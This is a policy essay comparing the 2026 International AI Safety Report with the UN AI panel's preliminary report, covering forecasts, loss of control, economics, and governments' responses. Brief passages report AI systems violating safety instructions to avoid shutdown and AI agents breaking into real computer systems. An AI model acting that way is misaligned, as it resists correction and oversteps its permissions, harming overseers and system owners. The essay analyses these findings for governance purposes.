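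## What the AI assessments have changed so far, and how their design matters

The two AI assessments have had little time to influence anyone. The second International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, and the UN panel's preliminary report came out in July. But both are public, so anyone can check how the experts handled the questions that divide governments. Governments have also already held one meeting about the UN findings.

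### Timelines

Bengio and colleagues use four OECD scenarios to illustrate how AI could progress by 2030. If progress stalls, AI systems will quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they will make too many mistakes to work without close supervision. If it slows, they will be useful assistants. If it continues at its recent pace, they will manage many professional tasks that would take a person a month. In the fourth scenario, progress accelerates, perhaps because AI systems speed up AI research. Experts disagree about which scenario is most likely.

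Bengio and colleagues also report forecasts of whether AI progress would soon become fast enough to fit the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. AI forecasting experts gave this a median chance of 20 per cent, and superforecasters gave it 8 per cent. The report's projections of computing power are harder to use, because it says in one passage that the amount used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 and in another that it could grow about 3,000-fold. Fivefold growth each year would produce the first figure in three years and the second in five, so the two projections may start from different dates.

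In a forecast that appeared in the Safety Report, experts gave models an even chance of solving 75 per cent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematical questions, by 2030. Five months later, the United Nations panel reported a leading score of 88 per cent. The two figures may not cover the same problems, but a government that had planned around the forecast would have prepared years too late.

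The panel lists the developments it expects in the short, medium and long term, but doesn't say when those periods begin or end or estimate how likely any of the developments are. It expects larger models and early agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision, then networks of agents, and finally systems that improve themselves. It also expects "established governance frameworks" in the medium term, so it is forecasting that governments will succeed at the task its report is meant to help them with.

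A worried official could read "long term" as 2029 and a sceptical one as 2070, and both could accept the list without changing their minds. Bengio was more informative when he answered questions at the launch. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that companies' progress could stall next month, though he knew of no evidence that it had. He said some people in the companies thought self-improving AI might be only 18 months to two years away, but he was agnostic. He also claimed that the report "really hammers" this uncertainty, but its section on trajectories mentions shortages of energy and data without describing a future in which progress stops.

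### Loss of control and expert disagreement

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They judged that the systems of 2025 could not yet cause this, and a later edition can confirm or withdraw that judgement. The United Nations panel wrote that the risk grows significantly as people give agents more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage it adequately. The panel cited laboratory tests in which systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It did not say whether any existing system could escape control in the real world, and it presented no opposing expert views.

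The two groups answered different questions, so a reader can't conclude from the documents alone that experts became more worried between February and July, though they may have.

The panel handled disagreement much better in economics. The lowest estimate it cites is that AI will add less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, while others put GDP 5 to 7 per cent higher by then. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The panel also reports that experts in one large survey disagreed mainly because they had different views of how labour markets would absorb AI. Their different views of how fast AI would advance explained little of the variation. Bengio told reporters almost the opposite, that economists typically disagree because they picture AI's future differently. If he is right, better forecasts of AI capabilities would bring economists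 closer together, but on the panel's evidence they would make little difference.

| | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress | Four scenarios for 2030 and some numerical forecasts | One sequence, without dates |
| Loss of control | Beyond the systems of 2025, which were improving in relevant areas | A growing risk that current methods cannot manage |
| Economic effects | Rival views on jobs and wages | Numerical ranges, with a reason for the disagreement |

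Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, described the report at the United Nations launch as "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the text moved towards the centre. This makes the findings harder to dismiss as one faction's opinion. But members who thought the danger was exaggerated presumably had to compromise too, so the report may express more concern than some of them felt. Members also did not have to endorse every point.

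Suppose 30 members put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 1 per cent and ten put it at 20 per cent. All 40 could sign a statement that nobody can rule one out. If the report printed both figures, sceptical and worried governments would each learn that some experts shared their view and others did not. Journalists would probably quote the 20 per cent figure, and each government could cite the figure it preferred, but governments can already interpret the vaguer statement as they like.

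### The evidence dilemma

The two assessments describe the evidence dilemma slightly differently. Bengio and colleagues warn equally against acting too early and waiting too long, while the United Nations panel, which took the idea from them, stresses the dangers of delay in its summary. Bengio and colleagues concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI capability because scientists understand those risks least, which makes the dilemma worst there.

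Bengio told reporters that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, it will grow about sixfold during an 18-month study; if it doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold. Either way, the published results will describe systems far weaker than those in use.

The panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists ways to get evidence sooner. Testers can put models in changing environments, because models may have memorised the answers to fixed tests. Researchers can examine what happens inside a model. Regulators can collect incident reports and data on how people use a system after its release. Faster evidence would help every government, but each would still have to decide how much was enough to act on. A government that fears an irreversible accident will want to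 act on less evidence than one that fears falling behind a rival.

UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports that at the launch, Secretary-General Guterres told governments "do not wait". As a political leader he was free to take a side, but minutes later the co-chairs explained that the panel makes no recommendations. A sceptical government could easily have mistaken his message for theirs.

### Who backed the Safety Report

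The 29 countries that nominated advisers to the 2026 edition include China, India, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and most large European economies. The previous edition had 30, according to the Social Science Research Council (2025). Nominating an adviser is a weak form of support, because the advisers gave only technical feedback and the report does not claim to represent their governments' views.

The United States is missing from the list, though that is not a formal refusal, and the list may be incomplete because the writers introduce it with "including". But they would have had little reason to leave out the leading AI power if it had nominated someone. American scientists and companies took part anyway. Bengio and colleagues had co-writers from Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they thank Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for reviewing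 the text. The UN panel has two American members, although their government voted against the appointments.

Two ministers drew different lessons in their forewords to the report. Britain's Kanishka Narayan hoped that a shared understanding of AI would build trust and help people adopt it. India's Ashwini Vaishnaw tied safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. He also highlighted thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" safety commitments. This shows a government adopting the assessors' vocabulary, though a minister has an obvious reason to use a report's terms when introducing it.

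### The Geneva Dialogue

Governments first discussed the UN panel's findings at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, five days after the report came out, so the report can hardly have shaped the agenda. *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, an account by ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that coordinated the preparations, describes discussions on opportunities, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights.

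Many of the speakers talked about access and capacity. Lacina Koné, head of the digital technology alliance Smart Africa, said that people wanted better jobs, health and education, not "better AI". Urvashi Aneja, the founder of an Indian research group, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least discussed AI divides. According to ITU, developing countries need help testing AI, setting standards for buying it and reporting incidents. The panel's findings support all of this, but developing countries had asked for access and a say in the rules before the panel existed. ITU's summary of the safety discussion covers human oversight, transparency and accountability, but does not mention loss of control.

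The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a Canadian research organisation, lists Guterres's priorities at the meeting as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Neither IISD nor ITU mentions any government commitment or agreed text.

Governments had made their interests clear before the launch. Bengio recalled at the United Nations briefing that when he and Ressa met the General Assembly on 19 June, member states asked many questions about the AI divide, the concentration of power and their own sovereignty.

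UN officials have made stronger claims for the report than this. Amandeep Gill, the under-secretary-general who coordinates the panel's secretariat, told UN News that its findings on unequal benefits were "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". But the panel reviewed existing research without replicating it, and governments can set aside a finding by not mentioning it.

### Reports, incidents and the autumn's diplomacy

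The reports have had little visible effect on national rules. Bengio and colleagues observed that a few jurisdictions had begun to write voluntary safety practices into law, and that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In both cases the assessors were describing what others had already done. The UN report came after the main American steps of early 2026, which were a planned protocol with China on terrorists' access to AI and a voluntary scheme for early government access to models. The Safety Report was available by then, but the administration had apparently nominated nobody to advise on it, so it was probably not waiting for the report's conclusions.

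A likelier cause is a new model, Anthropic's Mythos. The United Nations panel recounts that in April it was finding unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs that month, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos.

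The US government seems to have intervened too. At the United Nations launch, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera said the government "took away" Mythos and another model, Fable 5, and had restored access the night before. He asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. The co-chairs replied that recommendations were not their job, and Ressa pointed out that the report had a box about Mythos. If Elizondo was right, a government had already acted on the danger described in the box.

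Other events in 2026 gave governments reasons to worry. AI agents broke into real computer systems, top developers paused some of their own work, and company heads appealed for restraint. The Security Council debate and the US–Chinese agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel came in September.

The content of that agreement fits the incidents better than it fits the reports. Governments alarmed by a break-in would want a way to reach each other after the next one. If the panel had persuaded them, they might have arranged independent testing or access to developers' data, both of which the panel found lacking. Britain's Foreign Secretary did ask for rigorous testing, but in the speech she treated the developers' own warnings as the urgent ones.

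This is weak evidence about causes, however. American and Chinese officials had been discussing AI since at least May, and Trump and Xi had other reasons to meet, including trade. Bengio addressed the Security Council alongside the company heads, so nobody can separate his influence from theirs. The incidents and the assessments also affect each other. The panel drew its account of Mythos largely from publications by Anthropic and Firefox's developers. Officials who had read that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions may have been quicker to treat a break-in as a warning, just as fears about CFC growth made the Antarctic ozone hole seem more significant.

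The UN sent its report to every government on the same day, so researchers cannot compare governments that received it with governments that did not. To trace its influence, they would need briefing papers, drafts or officials' recollections. For now, the incidents and the companies' decisions look like the main reason governments discussed AI so urgently in the autumn. Neither those events nor the reports appear to have changed governments' main positions, least of all the American rejection of global controls.

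### Independence from governments

Bengio defended the panel's independence at the United Nations briefing, telling reporters that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth. He gave the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. People who had seen that process advised the panel to keep science and policy apart, and its members have promised not to take instructions from any government. This independence also makes it easier for governments to disown the panel's text than an IPCC summary they have approved.

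The United Nations panel's report still contains political positions. The panel writes that it "proceeds from the premise" that the UN is the foremost global forum on cross-border risks of this scale, which the United States disputes. It also calls a UN platform a promising place for continuing talks with AI developers, and suggests that a global fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. It describes a shift from moderating content to regulating the design of AI systems as the most urgent change in governance. These may be good ideas, but an American official could reject the report as the UN arguing for a larger role, without disputing any of its science.

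A report that offers no direction may not lead to action. At the launch, an AFP journalist pointed out that climate scientists had described their problem for decades without success. The panel could offer direction without taking sides by making its advice conditional. For example, it could explain which tests would suit a government that mainly fears misuse and which would suit one that mainly fears dependence on foreign models.

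The panel promises to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and is ready to accept new tasks from member states. Governments could therefore choose some of the questions it studies while the experts kept control of the findings. This would address part of the developing countries' complaint about the panel's administration, though the most active governments might fill its agenda with their own concerns.

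### Speed and the number of assessments

Ressa said the members wrote their report in about a month and a half, with figures that run to May. Bengio and colleagues ran a fuller review that included 18 companies and dozens of civil society groups, and their newest evidence was at least two months old when they published.

The faster document has more errors. According to the United Nations panel's summary, more than 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. The economics chapter puts the figure at roughly 60 per cent since 1940, and only for the United States. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", when they presumably meant "unanimous". These errors do not undermine the main findings, but they help anyone who wants to call the report careless. A review as long as the IPCC's would have caught them, but the findings would have come out far too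 late to be useful.

Short briefs on single subjects could be fast and careful. The panel plans to issue them as problems arise, and the first topics it has suggested include the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. Loss of control is not among them, although the list is open. A brief on loss of control could do more for governments that start from incompatible premises than another general survey.

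Having two assessments allows some division of labour, and one body could carry on if the other lost its support. Losing support is a real possibility for the UN panel, which says it could not have done its work without Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. But the two are only a weak check on each other, because the panel relies on the Safety Report for several important claims about deception, evaluation and governance. In theory, a government that distrusts the UN could also use the Safety Report instead, though the United States does not appear to have done so.

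### Company data and company employees

An assessment that excluded companies' own publications would miss much of the newest evidence, including most of what outsiders know about Mythos. But companies decide what outsiders can examine. The United Nations panel gives the example of a tool that reads a model's internal activity to judge whether the model is being honest. Outsiders cannot check such a tool on a closed model unless the developer gives them unusually deep access. Ressa said that independent evaluators and official statisticians should have access that still protects users' privacy. The panel cannot force companies to provide it, and a company that offered it might expect a say in how the results were presented.

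The panel's report lists its members by country and omits their employers, so readers cannot identify the four technology company employees Tony Oweke counted. Bengio and colleagues print the writers' affiliations and use companies as reviewers. The UN panel could easily print affiliations too. Excluding company staff would have a bigger downside, because the panel would lose people with inside knowledge of the systems. Hospitals and banks that buy AI systems could also supply experts to challenge developers' claims, as companies that used CFCs did on the ozone treaty's technical panels.

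### Rules the resolution left open

The founding resolution left some of the panel's rules of procedure unsettled, which helped 40 people who had never worked together start quickly. But the report does not specify how many members can object before a consensus stops being "broad". If the panel writes those rules during a dispute over loss of control, the losing side will suspect that the others wrote them to win.

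When governments start from incompatible premises, the most important design choice is how to report disagreement. Presenting the range of expert views with the reasons behind them shows what evidence would matter, while wording vague enough to satisfy everyone gives nobody a reason to reconsider. Published rules for reaching findings are nearly as important, because governments that dislike a finding will look for faults in the process. Independent data matter most on loss of control, where developers decide who can access the most advanced systems. It matters less whether there is one body or two, or whether the main report appears every year or every 18 months, as long as short briefs cover urgent developments.

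### What to look for in New York

The panel's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The gap of about ten months between the two reports is enough time for the outside consultation that the first one lacked. Readers can then check whether the panel has added dates to its trajectories, given rival estimates for loss of control and published its rules.

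Any effect on governments will be harder to see, but their later positions can be compared with their speeches and votes of 2026. If a delegation changes its position in New York and cites a specific finding as the reason, it will be reasonable to think the panel influenced it, especially if no major incident has happened in the meantime. If delegates discuss the same four themes and again leave without commitments, there will be little sign that a fuller report made a difference.

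So far the United States has objected to the panel's mandate, its selection and the UN's competence. If American officials started disputing the panel's estimate of a particular danger, they would be treating its findings as important enough to contest.
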